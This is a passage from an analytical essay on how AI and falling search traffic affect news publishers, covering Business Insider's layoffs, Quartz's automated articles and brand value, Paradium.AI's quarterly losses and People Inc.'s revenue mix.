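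Business Insider cut another 10 newsroom jobs in May 2026 and over 20 product and technology jobs in September, according to TheWrap's *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*. On December 2 the company announced that it would cut another 25% of its staff. In a memo, chief executive Christian Baesler attributed the cut to less reliable traffic from search engines and social platforms, and to AI, which "answers more and more questions directly." Similarweb estimates that visits fell 73% in five years, which supports his claim about traffic. By his account, AI contributed to the job losses by answering readers' questions elsewhere, rather than by writing Business Insider's articles.

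Business Insider says original reporting and exclusives rose from 40% of its output in 2024 to 80% by August 2026, according to Press Gazette's *Business Insider cuts one in four staff after 73% traffic plunge*. Business Insider hasn't published the totals, so the higher share doesn't show that it is producing more original reporting, the outcome that defenders of automation promise. For example, if a site publishes 100 articles, 40 of them original, and then drops 50 of the others, its original share rises to 80% but it still publishes 40 original articles.

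Business Insider's new structure resembles what Quartz seems to be doing. A "reach" team will produce breaking news and personal essays to attract readers, and a "depth" team will write for subscribers. The main difference is that Business Insider intends to pay journalists for both.

### Whether the name keeps its value

Hobson thought income from Quartz's automated articles might support more ambitious journalism, but that the articles might instead damage the reputation that gives that journalism its value. Hobson didn't know enough about Quartz's finances or editing to say which was more likely.

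Damage to a reputation can take a long time to show up in the accounts. Advertisers and portals know the Quartz name from years when 60 people worked on its articles, and some will keep paying for it after the website has changed. Three years after G/O bought Quartz, Spanfeller told Tobitt that there was "a strong affinity for Quartz in the advertising marketplace". So even good results in 2026 would not settle whether the brand can survive, because Quartz might still be using up the reputation that earlier journalists built.

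The automated articles may do little harm to the newsletters, because readers who know Quartz only from its morning email, as some did in its first year, would not notice what happens on the homepage. The articles are more likely to put off new readers, whose first impression of Quartz will usually be one of them, and journalists deciding whether to work there.

A publisher's reputation may also be more valuable than it used to be. Publishing executives told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that chatbots tend to cite established news brands, and the innovation chief at *Forbes* said the company could no longer rely on scale. If they are right, sacrificing reputation for volume is a worse trade than it once was. These executives all have brands to promote, but the falling traffic figures lend their view some support.

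Critics of AI publishing often cite Paradium.AI, which was called The Arena Group when it published *Sports Illustrated*'s invented authors. In August 2026 it changed its name, described itself as an AI company and bought a business that turns data into stories. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* that in November it announced a third-quarter loss of $3.6 million, compared with a profit of $6.9 million a year earlier. The following table adds revenue from finanzen.at's *Arena Group* (2026) and first-quarter figures from Quartr's *Paradium.AI (PAAI) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

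| Quarter | Revenue | Change in a year | Net result | Result a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2026 | $20.4 million | −36% | loss of $2.7 million | profit of $4.0 million |
| Third, 2026 | $20.5 million | −31% | loss of $3.6 million | profit of $6.9 million |

Revenue dropped by a third in the first quarter, months before the new name, and was almost the same in the third quarter, so the August change can't have caused most of the decline. The company blamed lower referral traffic, including from Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones. In the first quarter it also had lower advertising rates, severance payments and the cost of combining its online shops. It was already adopting AI heavily by then, so AI may have contributed too, for example if readers liked the articles less or Google showed them less often. Nothing published so far separates that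 effect from the general loss of traffic.

Like Quartz, People Inc. lost most of its Google traffic, but its digital revenue grew by 2% in the third quarter of 2026, to $289 million. Sources other than visits to its websites, such as licensing and events, brought in 43% of that. It still laid off 195 people. The difference between the two companies probably has more to do with where their money comes from than with who writes their articles. For Quartz, that makes the newsletters and syndication deals more important than the number of articles on the website. The best early signs of damage to the brand would be more people unsubscribing from the newsletters or lower advertising rates in them. Redbrick has both figures but has not published them.
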